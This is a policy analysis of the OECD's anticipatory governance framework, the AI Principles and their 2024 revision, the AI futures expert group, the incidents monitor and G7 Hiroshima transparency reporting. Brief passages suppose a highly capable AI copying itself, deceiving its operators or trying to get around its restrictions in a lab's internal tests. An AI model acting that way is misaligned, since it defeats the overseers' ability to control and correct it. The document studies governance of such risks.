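# The OECD's anticipatory governance and its bearing on AI policy and frontier AI risk

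## What is the OECD's anticipatory governance, and who is behind it?

Anticipatory governance is an approach to technology policy in which governments try to steer a technology during its development, instead of only regulating the finished product. They use foresight, public engagement and adaptable rules. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body where governments, mostly of wealthy democracies, compare and co-ordinate their policies. It has been developing its own version of anticipatory governance since the mid-2010s, starting with brain technologies, and published a general framework for emerging technologies in 2024. A different part of the organisation looks after the OECD's AI Principles.

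Frontier AI risk is the hardest test for an approach like this. It is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Against such a risk, the OECD can mostly offer only advice that governments and companies are free to reject, so it matters what kind of advice it gives and which officials are responsible for it.

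### What a Recommendation does

The OECD (2025) counted about 270 legal instruments in force in its yearly update on standards, the vast majority of them not legally binding. The exceptions include Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, and international agreements, which bind their parties.

An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding. The OECD Council, where ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission sit, adopts it, and non-members may also adhere to it. According to notes at the back of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019), practice gives such a text "great moral force", and adherents should do their utmost to carry it out in full. A member that does not intend to do so usually abstains. Ministers can also issue a Declaration, which sets out general principles or long-term goals and is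 not legally binding either. Both are soft law, a term for principles, standards, guidelines and codes that carry political or moral weight but that no court can enforce.

Any pressure comes largely from reporting. The Council told its science committee to monitor implementation of the neurotechnology Recommendation and report back within five years, then at least every ten years. The first report was therefore due by December 2024. The OECD listed eleven Recommendations on which committees or the Council received such reports between May 2024 and June 2025. Neurotechnology is not among them, so the report came either early or late.

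### Two committees, two working parties

The Working Party on Bio-, Nano- and Converging Technologies (BNCT) reports to the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy, which reports to the Council. "Converging" refers to fields that merge, as neuroscience, engineering and AI do in brain-computer interfaces. BNCT ran the project behind the neurotechnology Recommendation. The Council gave BNCT the job of writing practical guidance on the Recommendation and hosting exchanges between governments on how they apply it.

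A separate OECD committee, the Digital Policy Committee, handles AI policy. In its terms of reference for outside AI experts, the OECD (2024) traces this committee to a 1982 Council resolution. In 2018 the committee convened an informal expert group to do preparatory work for the AI Principles. In early 2022 it turned a later informal group, on national AI policies, into an official body, the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO). AIGO's delegates are mostly the national officials in charge of AI policy. The OECD says AIGO's mandate covers reviews of national AI policies, impact assessment, support for governments in assessing and managing AI risks, and "foresight work on AI and on related emerging technologies".

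That last item brings AIGO's work close to BNCT's, but neither working party has authority over the other. Their parent committees can work together when members want them to. The committees began joint work on a Recommendation on quantum technologies, and ministers welcomed the finished text in June 2026 (OECD, 2026).

### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British academic David Collingridge, is a problem of timing in controlling new technology. Early on, a government can easily change a technology's course, but it does not yet know what harm to expect, and rules written without that knowledge may block something useful. By the time the harm is clear, firms have invested and users depend on the product, so changing course is expensive or impossible.

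The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023), a chapter of its *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook*, uses the dilemma as a central argument for working "upstream", during research and design. The chapter concedes that predicting a particular technology's path is "notoriously difficult or even impossible". Officials can instead explore several possible paths, so that they have options ready when one starts to come true. They can also bring funders, researchers, firms and the public into the discussion before designs are fixed, and begin with guidelines and codes that are easier to revise than statutes.

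This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it. Foresight reduces ignorance only somewhat, and early rules are easy to change partly because they aren't binding. Someone still has to decide when the evidence justifies firmer rules.

The ideas are older than the OECD's use of them. The chapter cites the American political scientist David Guston on anticipatory governance and the philosopher René von Schomberg on responsible research and innovation, the effort to build attention to values and consequences into research from the start. Writers on responsible innovation hold that responsibility should direct new technologies towards large social problems as well as make bad side effects less likely. The OECD adopted both aims, and its texts give roughly equal weight to limiting risk and getting useful technology built.

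### From neurotechnology to a general framework

BNCT's project "Neurotechnology and Society" ran from 2015 to 2019. A steering group of delegates and appointed experts oversaw workshops with researchers, doctors, companies and civil society, and helped draft the principles. The Council adopted the principles on 11 December 2019, and the OECD calls them the first international standard in the field.

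The OECD set out nine principles there, all for neurotechnology in health. Several are anticipatory. Under these, developers should take ethics and public concerns into account at the planning and design stage, oversight bodies should have the expertise for horizon scanning and scenario planning, and those involved should set up mechanisms to prevent harmful uses before a device reaches the market. Other provisions are closer to ordinary regulation, such as the one against using personal brain data to discriminate in employment or insurance.

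The 2021 Recommendation for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation came from the OECD's regulatory specialists. It recommends that the people who write and enforce rules look further ahead and adapt sooner. The 2019 text had concentrated on what happens earlier, in laboratories, funding agencies and firms.

The 2023 chapter joined these strands in a scheme with three tiers. Values say what is worth protecting or promoting. Design criteria describe good governance: anticipation, inclusivity and alignment, adaptivity, and international co-operation. Tools put the criteria into practice, and the OECD examined three of them:

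- Forward-looking technology assessment, for anticipation. This is a structured study of a technology's likely social, economic, environmental and legal effects. The practice took institutional form some fifty years ago, when the United States Congress set up its Office of Technology Assessment.
- Public and stakeholder engagement, for inclusivity and alignment.
- Soft law, for adaptivity.

The chapter deliberately left the choice of values open and offered a process for bringing values into technology. But a year later, the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) (the Framework) said governments should start from "foundational values shared by liberal democracies". The Framework covers AI, synthetic biology, advanced materials, neurotechnology and quantum technology. It cites the release of generative AI, which surprised many, as a reason to anticipate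 better.

BNCT's role in the Framework is less clear than its role in the neurotechnology Recommendation. In the Framework's policy highlights, the OECD introduces the science committee but does not name BNCT. However, David Winickoff, an OECD policy analyst, presented the 2023 chapter together with the neurotechnology work in OECD (2023) slides. He is evidently also the "David Wijnkoop" identified as BNCT's secretary in a September 2025 Asia Economy interview, *OECD to Include Biosecurity and Data Access in Recommendations*. The Framework also draws on the neurotechnology Recommendation as a precedent. The documents support the claim that BNCT helped develop the approach, but not that it wrote the Framework.

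### What ministers agreed to

Science ministers met in Paris on 23 and 24 April 2024 and adopted the OECD's *Declaration on Transformative Science, Technology and Innovation Policies* (2024). The text names the European Union and 44 countries, including the United States but not China. The wording distinguishes between what ministers "commit" to do, what they "call on" the OECD to do, and the Framework, which they "welcome".

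By welcoming the Framework, ministers did not commit their governments to apply its five elements or to report on them. The OECD classes the Framework as a policy paper, which is not a legal instrument and sits a step below a Recommendation. OECD staff wrote in 2026 that it had been "endorsed at ministerial level", which is stronger than the ministers' own word, "welcomed".

In the same Declaration, ministers also promised to develop science and innovation agendas that are more "inclusive, agile, anticipatory", though only "as appropriate", and to promote foresight and strategic intelligence. A Declaration is soft law, so a government that does neither breaks a political promise but not a legal duty. The OECD text provides for a stocktaking after five to ten years, which is a very long time for frontier AI.

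### The five elements

The Framework has five parts, each with a list of key actions, and governments are meant to adapt them to the technology. Quantum computing, whose benefits and risks are still fairly speculative, will require different work from synthetic biology, where industrial production has begun. Where regulation already exists or is on its way, as in the OECD's example of AI, governments may mainly need to fill gaps and co-ordinate.

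**Guiding values.** A government should put values at the centre of innovation policy, then identify which ones a particular technology puts at stake. To do this, it needs forums where different communities can debate the question, help for people who lack the means to take part, and reliable information. The values should then shape research agendas, the design of research and the technology, and regulation.

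**Strategic intelligence** is usable knowledge about where a technology may go and what it may do. In the OECD's description, officials first scan the horizon for weak signals of important technologies. They then diagnose each candidate along six dimensions to judge how much concern it deserves and whether the time is right to intervene. Finally, they appraise risks, uncertainties and possible futures more fully, involving more experts and members of the public. The OECD also recommends that governments fund foresight and assessment bodies and link them across agencies and borders. Scanning, at least, is already common. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025.

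**Stakeholder engagement.** Officials should use the same six-part diagnosis to decide how widely and deeply to consult. They choose a method according to whether they want to inform people, consult them or design policy with them. The OECD recommends research teams that mix disciplines, standing platforms with industry and civil society, and deliberative processes in which citizens help set research strategy. It also warns against letting vocal vested interests dominate, which is a hazard in AI because a few companies hold most of the expertise.

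**Agile regulation** means rules designed to be tested and revised often. The OECD asks for repeated regulatory assessment and for co-ordination between regulators who usually work apart. It favours testbeds and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, and outcome-based requirements, which specify the result and let the firm choose the method. It says governments should involve companies early, for instance through "ethics-by-design", and consider principles, technical standards and codes of conduct. The OECD calls these "complementary approaches to public governance", meaning that such soft law works alongside public authority.

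**International co-operation.** Governments should hold forward-looking talks in inclusive forums, agree on what counts as evidence, work together on the ethics of science, and develop international principles and technical standards based on shared values.

Nearly all of this concerns processes and capacities. The key actions contain no deadlines and no threshold of danger beyond which a government should restrict a technology or halt its development. That suits a text meant to cover technologies from nanomaterials to AI, but a government could follow the whole list and still have no plan for a specific severe hazard.

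### The approach in use

The OECD presents its Neurotechnology Toolkit, which is meant to help governments implement the 2019 Recommendation, as an example of the Framework in use. According to the OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*, staff developed the toolkit with policy makers and others in the field, built it mainly around the five elements, and arranged possible actions and examples under 13 implementation goals. The OECD and the World Health Organization have also produced TArGET Health, a tool for assessing emerging technologies in public health. Both show that officials can turn the Framework into practical tools, but neither is evidence that a government has governed better as a result.

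Synthetic biology, the engineering of living systems, offers a fuller test. Pierre Sarliève and Laura Victoria García wrote *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology*, which the OECD (2026) published on 21 May. They compared countries across five kinds of policy instrument: national strategies, funding, regulation, consultation platforms, and advisory bodies.

The OECD found activity under every heading of the Framework. Governments have set up ethics advisory bodies and tied funding to public benefit, and foresight exercises and public consultations have become more common. Some regulators are trying out sandboxes, typically in addition to existing rules. But implementation "remains uneven", according to the OECD summary. Many countries state the principles in a strategy but have not yet fully built them into policy instruments. Their capacity for strategic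 intelligence is fragmented, their engagement with the public is often intermittent, and regulators still struggle with products that fall under several mandates. The OECD argues that the underlying problem is poor integration, because most countries already have the instruments but rarely run them as one system.

The positive findings call for some caution. The paper sorts national policies under the Framework's headings, and a policy can fit a heading without having been influenced by the Framework. Governments were consulting the public on biotechnology long before 2024. The finding of unevenness is more informative, because it comes from the organisation that promotes the approach and concerns a field where regulators have decades of experience.

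The paper also feeds into a planned legal instrument. In June 2025 the OECD reported that BNCT and the science committee had started work on a Recommendation on responsible innovation in synthetic biology. That September, Asia Economy reported that it would be released in April 2026. By May 2026 the title had widened to "Emerging Biotechnologies", and Sarliève and García expected it "by the end of 2026". Ministers welcomed the quantum Recommendation at their June meeting, but the OECD's account of the meeting lists no Recommendation on biotechnology. The Council has adopted a Recommendation in December before, the one on neurotechnology, but as of early December 2026 there is no confirmation that it has adopted this one.

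## How does the approach connect with the OECD AI Principles?

The AI Principles are five years older than the Framework and were one of its sources. OECD staff later applied the Framework's five elements to AI in a paper published in February 2025.

### The 2019 Recommendation

"AI Principles" is the common name for the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Council adopted on 22 May 2019. An informal group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and academia did the preparatory work, which the digital committee turned into a draft. The OECD calls the Recommendation the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

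The first half of the Principles contains five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in building or running an AI system. They concern inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The second half contains five recommendations to governments: to invest in research, build up shared data and computing infrastructure, shape a favourable policy environment, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally.

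Forty-two countries initially signed the OECD AI Principles, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019). They were the 36 OECD members at the time, including the United States, and six non-members: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD, 2019). China did not sign, but a month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. By May 2024 there were 47 adherents, including the European Union.

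In *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the 2024 revision, the OECD defends keeping the Principles non-binding. It argues that countries differ in culture and economic make-up, and that a non-binding text lets each government implement the Principles in its own way and at a manageable pace. This flexibility helps explain why so many governments could agree to the text. It also means that a government's adherence alone is little evidence of what it requires of AI developers.

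### The new definition of an AI system

In November 2023 the Council changed only the definition of an AI system. The original definition was a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The new one covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". The Council also added "content" to the list of outputs, to make clear that generative AI is included, and recognised that some systems keep adapting after deployment.

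For severe risk, the change to "objectives" matters most. A model may acquire objectives in training that nobody specified, and a strict reading of the 2019 wording might have excluded such a system from the Principles. The digital committee approved a draft of the amendment on 16 October and the Council adopted it on 8 November, so the OECD can update a Recommendation in weeks when the change is narrow and members agree.

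Lawmakers elsewhere have borrowed the definition. The OECD lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States among those that have used its definitions in legislation and regulation, and a later OECD paper adds the United Nations. These are the OECD's own claims, and the later paper counts guidance as well as law. Still, this is a real but narrow route from soft law into binding law, because a definition determines which systems a law covers and leaves open what their developers must do.

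### The May 2024 revision

Ministers adopted a broader revision on 3 May 2024, after the digital committee's five-year report to the Council. That report found the Recommendation still "fully relevant" but in need of updating, partly because of generative AI. The main changes that bear on severe risk are these:

| Subject | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Systems should pose no unreasonable safety risk, including under foreseeable misuse | Adds security risks, and mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways |
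| Human control and misuse | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | Safeguards such as human agency and oversight, including against intentional misuse and uses outside the intended purpose |
| Information integrity | No specific provision | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting free expression |
| Business conduct | Risk management in each phase of a system's life | Adds responsible business conduct and co-operation with suppliers and users |
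| Work between jurisdictions | General co-operation and shared technical standards | Adds "interoperable" governance, meaning national rules that can differ but still work together |

The provision on overriding and decommissioning AI systems comes closest to concerns about loss of control. It calls for mechanisms to be in place "as appropriate", but does not specify who must provide them, who decides when a system's behaviour is bad enough to use them, or how to check beforehand that they work. That last omission might not matter much for an ordinary product, but it matters more for a highly capable system that could copy itself or deceive its operators, because making sure the mechanism still works is the hard part there.

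The addition on misuse is useful too, since much of the concern about frontier AI is about people using models for cyberattacks or weapons. But the Council's list of risks to manage is fairly ordinary. It covers harmful bias, human rights (including safety, security and privacy), labour rights and intellectual property. The list is open-ended, so a developer could include catastrophic misuse, but the text doesn't single it out.

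The revision both strengthened and weakened the transparency principle. AI actors should now give information about a system's "capabilities and limitations", which could cover dangerous capabilities. But the Council now recommends plain explanations of how a system reached its output only "where feasible and useful", a qualification added to the 2019 text as a concession to the difficulty of explaining what large models do.

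### What the revision leaves out

The 2024 text contains no capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a developer must add protections. It doesn't require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, although its description of the AI system lifecycle includes testing and evaluation. It also sets no conditions for when a developer should stop training a model, and its provision on decommissioning concerns systems that already exist.

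Some of this was deliberate. In its post on the revision, the OECD explains that the Principles deal with "tangible" risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations, and that it handles "hypothetical scenarios" in other ways, such as horizon scanning. This division suits a text that 47 adherents have to accept, but it leaves the gravest risks mostly to foresight, which produces advice about possible futures and no obligations. If a hypothetical risk quickly becomes tangible, someone has to bring it under the Principles.

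Soon after the revision, in mid-2024, the OECD asked the public in *Seeking your views* how governments or companies could set thresholds and what requirements should apply to systems that exceed them. With researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, it also surveyed 166 experts on 98 statements in September and October 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, and most thought a company should publicly disclose when it crosses one. But they did not agree on how to justify particular thresholds or on what else a company should do after a breach. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are the right tool, and they acknowledge that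 this may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are.

In February 2025 the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, discussed risk thresholds with experts from AI, nuclear power and aviation. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the benchmark used in aviation, which is that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for frontier AI, which has little accident history and a huge range of uses. Others pointed out that the nuclear industry was also young when people began to discuss thresholds for it. What to do when a model crosses a threshold remained an open question at the end.

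None of this work has put thresholds into the Principles. The digital committee's next report to the Council is due by May 2029, and later reports may be up to ten years apart. The Council can act sooner, as it did with the definition, but a threshold would be much harder to agree on than a definition.

### Which text influenced which

The Principles influenced the Framework. *Realising the Transformative Potential of Technology* (Winickoff, 2023), a set of slides on the draft Framework from September 2023, lists the Recommendations on AI, neurotechnology and agile regulation as key sources. The 2019 Recommendation on AI already contained some of what the OECD later called "agile regulation", including advice that governments consider testing AI systems in a controlled environment.

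Influence in the other direction is harder to show for the 2024 revision. Science ministers had welcomed the Framework less than two weeks earlier, and some of the new wording resembles the Framework's. In 2019 the Council recommended an "agile transition" from research to deployment, mostly about getting products into use. In 2024 it recommended an "agile policy environment" and outcome-based approaches, which are much closer to the Framework. But the OECD attributes the revision to the digital committee's own review and doesn't mention the Framework in its account of the changes. Both texts could instead have drawn on the 2021 Recommendation on agile regulation.

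The clearest link came afterwards, when *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sorted AI policy under the Framework's five elements. The digital committee approved this AIGO paper in December 2024, but the authors also presented it to BNCT and the science committee, and they thank delegates to both for their input. Winickoff helped co-ordinate the wider project to which the paper belonged. The paper also repeats a phrase from Winickoff's slides, which called for values to run through a technology's whole life, "not merely as an aspirational initial statement". The two sides of the organisation were therefore in contact, but the paper doesn't record what BNCT's delegates asked for or whether they changed anything.

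### The five elements applied to AI

Perset and colleagues treat the AI Principles as the main example of guiding values. As ways to put these values into practice, they cite the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website with data on national AI policies, and a catalogue of tools that developers can use to check for problems such as bias. They place the AI Incidents Monitor and the Expert Group on AI Futures under strategic intelligence.

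They interpret stakeholder engagement generously, counting blog posts and a LinkedIn community of more than 30,000 members as well as public consultations and a network of over 400 experts. They also class AIGO as "collaborative engagement", although its members are mainly government officials. Their examples of international co-operation include United Nations work, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the OECD's 2024 merger with the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental body.

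Under agile regulation, the paper discusses regulatory sandboxes, standards and due diligence. In a sandbox, the regulator waives certain rules, typically for about six months. Norway's, which opened in 2020, deals with AI projects that use personal data. Spain's helps firms prepare for the EU's AI Act, and Singapore set one up for generative AI in 2023. The paper notes that regulators may lack the technical expertise to run sandboxes well. It does not raise a further problem for frontier AI. A sandbox can help regulators learn whether a rule is too strict, but it offers little protection if the model itself is dangerous and the developer is already running it on its own computers.

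Due diligence is more promising because it can begin before a product exists. Under the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, a company should identify, prevent and reduce the harm it causes or contributes to, and account for how it does so. For AI, this could mean setting limits on what the company will build, working out who might misuse a system, and designing safeguards early. The same expectations apply to suppliers and investors. Norway's wealth fund, worth $1.4 trillion, announced in 2023 that it would ask companies in its portfolio to show they manage AI risks in line with OECD standards.

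The OECD's due diligence standards for gold are voluntary in law, but major bullion markets in London, Dubai, Istanbul and India require proof that traders follow them. A firm that ignores the standards can't sell its gold there. AI has no such gatekeeper yet. In June 2024, one member of the futures group suggested that companies that rent out computing power might fill this role by suspending a customer when they see warning signs, much as a bank blocks a credit card.

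*Steering AI's Future* classifies activities that were mostly already under way. The Principles, the Norwegian sandbox, the incidents monitor and the futures group all predate the Framework, so they can't be results of it. The paper's stated aim is to "illustrate" how the elements apply to AI. It doesn't measure whether any of these activities reduced harm or changed a company's decision, and it describes many of the efforts as "still nascent".

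### The incidents monitor

The OECD launched the AI Incidents Monitor in November 2023. It uses machine learning to find and classify news reports of harm from AI, and of hazards that could lead to harm. The monitor is meant to help policy makers see patterns early, including weak signals of future threats.

Its main weakness is that it relied solely on the media when *Steering AI's Future* came out. Perset and colleagues concede that the resulting picture is probably incomplete and possibly unrepresentative. This limitation is especially serious for frontier AI. The media will report public failures, such as a chatbot that embarrasses an airline, but they won't learn that a model tried to get around its restrictions during a laboratory's internal tests unless the laboratory publishes the result or somebody leaks it. An early warning system most needs information about near misses of that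 kind.

As of February 2025, the OECD was developing a process for outsiders to submit and correct incident reports, and planned to add court rulings and decisions by oversight bodies. There is no confirmation that it has since done either. Even if it has, court rulings come long after the event, and open submissions depend on people who know about an incident being willing to report it. The OECD was also working on a common reporting framework, which would make incident reports from different countries easier to compare but would not require anyone to file one.

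### The futures group

The Expert Group on AI Futures, which began work in July 2023, is the part of the OECD's AI work that deals most directly with severe risk. Its co-chairs were Francesca Rossi of IBM, Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for work on AI safety. By mid-2024 the group had more than 65 members.

The group started with a literature review, discussions and public input. According to the OECD's (2024) summary of the September meeting, members then rated 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions in a survey that began in August 2023. They scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and actionability. Importance combined the size of an effect with its probability, while actionability measured how much a group of like-minded countries could do about it over the next 10 to 20 years. Staff also calculated how much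 members disagreed on each item.

One weakness of the actionability scale is that the OECD told members to assume political will exists and to think about what like-minded countries could achieve. For a risk such as a race to build powerful AI, most of the problem is the lack of political will and the presence of rivals who are not like-minded. A high score therefore shows only that a policy could work if governments wanted it. Some members also thought the results favoured familiar subjects, including AI safety, and that the survey paid too little attention to the speed of change.

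The final list had 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The group chose ten of each for the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). Its priority risks include cyberattacks, concentration of power and disasters in critical systems. Two others, both central to the debate on frontier AI, are that companies and countries may race ahead without investing enough in safety and that developers may lack adequate methods to align a system's objectives with what people want. The group also listed the risk that governments would fail to keep up, which would threaten anticipatory governance.

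Several of the priority policies go beyond soft law. The first is clearer rules on liability for harm from AI, which need courts to enforce them. Another is to restrict or prevent "red line" uses. *Steering AI's Future* suggests that governments "consider approaches" to restricting such uses, whereas *AI's potential futures*, an OECD blog summary of the report, recommends that governments explicitly ban them. Other priorities include disclosure of how developers built and tested their models, risk management throughout a system's life, and measures to slow competitive races. The OECD's own foresight exercise therefore points towards binding rules, even though the organisation's main AI instrument is voluntary. However, the report is a policy paper, and governments are not required to respond to it.

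At the June 2024 meeting summarised in OECD (2024), members disagreed about how much to focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level or greater ability across a broad range of tasks. Some wanted a dedicated stream of work on it and asked what governments should do if it arrived by 2027 or sooner. Others thought the subject already got too much attention and that the group should concentrate on risks with better evidence. When one member asked for more on national security, OECD staff replied that defence is outside the organisation's remit. This prevents the OECD from making recommendations on much of the policy response to military AI and rivalry between states.

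In November 2024 the group considered a project to identify technically and politically feasible "red lines" for AI in high-risk industries. According to the OECD (2025), one expert called the idea timely but warned that bans could block useful applications. Members settled instead on more scenarios about future AI capabilities and AI's effects on particular sectors, because they saw scenarios as the group's comparative advantage.

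## What has the Hiroshima reporting shown about AI developers?

Companies don't have to tell the OECD how they apply the AI Principles. The closest thing to such reporting is a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7. Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and some forty other organisations have used it to report publicly on how they manage the risks of AI. Their reports give a fair picture of what companies are willing to say in public, but are poor evidence of how well their safeguards work.

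### From a G7 code to an OECD questionnaire

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit in Japan, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October that year its leaders agreed on a set of guiding principles and a Code of Conduct, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a background page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of the most advanced systems. It contains 11 actions:

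1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on what systems can and can't do, and on suitable and unsuitable uses.
4. Share information and report incidents to other organisations.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
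7. Develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content and trace its origin.
8. Prioritise research on safety and on risks to society.
9. Prioritise systems that help with global problems such as climate change and health.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property.

Under the first action, the G7 lists risks that deserve developers' attention, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Code therefore addresses frontier AI risk more directly than the AI Principles do, although it sets no threshold at which a developer must stop.

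The Code also came without a system for checking whether companies followed it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7's digital officials asked the OECD to work out how to monitor voluntary use of the Code, and the leaders backed the idea at their summit in Apulia. The OECD had already contributed a report on generative AI to the package of G7 texts that includes the Code.

The Hiroshima reporting falls within AIGO's field, not BNCT's. The OECD's account of the tool's origins, in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, traces the request to the G7's Digital and Tech Working Group and doesn't mention BNCT. Even so, the reporting puts several elements of anticipatory governance into practice. A voluntary code with a questionnaire that the OECD revised after 15 months is a clear case of agile regulation. Companies, academics and civil society helped to write the questions. The answers give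 governments some strategic intelligence about companies' methods. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, participants at a session in New Delhi in February 2026 discussed how voluntary frameworks could complement national policies through "faster learning cycles", which is close to the OECD's own case for agile regulation.

### How the reporting works

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped shape the questionnaire, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk. Twenty organisations from 10 countries then tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included developers of advanced systems, start-ups, research institutions and AI auditing specialists, according to a G7 summary,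 *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

The OECD launched the finished version on 7 February 2025, with 39 questions under seven themes:

- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting on advanced AI systems
- organisational governance and incident management
- content authentication and provenance
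- research and investment in safety
- human and global interests

A participating organisation answers every question and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD then publishes them in full. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that supporting links work, but not whether the answers are true. Participants may appear under a "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process), but the OECD states that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code.

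The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand page if its conduct doesn't match its report. This is a mild sanction. Staff don't verify the answers, so a journalist, researcher or employee would usually have to find the mismatch first.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. At the launch, the OECD (2026) explained that the new form distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. The form also covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, for instance by browsing the web or running code. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 post on the first results, says this lets readers see how many organisations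 report a practice and how they carry it out.

Version 2.0 also extends the reporting "beyond large model developers", with a particular focus on small and medium-sized firms, according to the OECD's press release (2026). Having more participants may spread good habits further, but the combined results now reveal less about frontier AI.

### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, as it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025). One more followed in May, and these 20 were the sample for the OECD's analysis that September. Five later reports brought the total for 2025 to 25. Under version 2.0, 31 organisations submitted reports between June and September 2026, and four more reports appeared in November. The OECD's public list gives this picture of the leading developers:

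| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes, in October | No, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

The companies that first promised to report all did so. By the February 2025 launch, thirteen had committed to reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Twelve of them reported by April and Amazon followed in October. The second round has gone less well so far. More than 50 organisations pledged to use version 2.0, but fewer than half of those named had published a report by late November 2026. The rest can still be included in the OECD's next analysis if they submit reports by 15 January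 2027.

Meta helped shape the questionnaire but has never published a report. Reporting is voluntary, so the OECD cannot make Meta or xAI take part. Chinese developers are absent because they are ineligible. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the main independent assessment of the first round, explains that participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the AI Principles. China meets none of these conditions. The rule also excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia.

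National encouragement seems to matter a good deal to whether organisations report. Japan started the process and supplied nine of the first 24 reports. No French organisation reported in 2025, but nine of the 31 organisations that reported in mid-2026, when France held the G7 presidency, were French.

### Risk, evaluation and incidents in the first round

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and called the results preliminary. The OECD's summary of their findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes a wide range of methods for identifying risk. Some organisations assess effects on society as a whole, while others look only at problems in a particular application. Larger technology firms concentrate more on systemic risks and have more advanced ways of evaluating them.

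To evaluate their systems, many organisations combine numerical measures with expert judgement and use red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They also test in secure environments and release systems in stages. Developers of highly capable models reported using capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, a tool the AI Principles lack. A few organisations said they were exploring security problems connected with artificial general intelligence.

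On incidents, organisations mostly described procedures, including response plans, specialised committees and board oversight. The OECD also saw more willingness to share lessons from failures. A questionnaire that companies fill in themselves could supply some of the inside information that the AI Incidents Monitor lacks, but the OECD's summary contains no count of incidents or near misses.

The OECD (2025) claimed when announcing the analysis that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports show only that developers say they are taking such steps. Some probably are, but the analysis included no independent evidence that could confirm this.

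### A worked example: AI agents in 2026

The 2026 figures on agents show how much readers can learn from the new format. *Governing agentic AI*, an OECD post of 1 December 2026 by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, draws them from the 31 reports submitted by September.

Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of these (77%) report specific practices for identifying risks from agents, and 16 describe how they cover agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight (31%) describe assessing the whole system around the model. These eight consider the tools the agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to, and the workflow and setting in which it operates.

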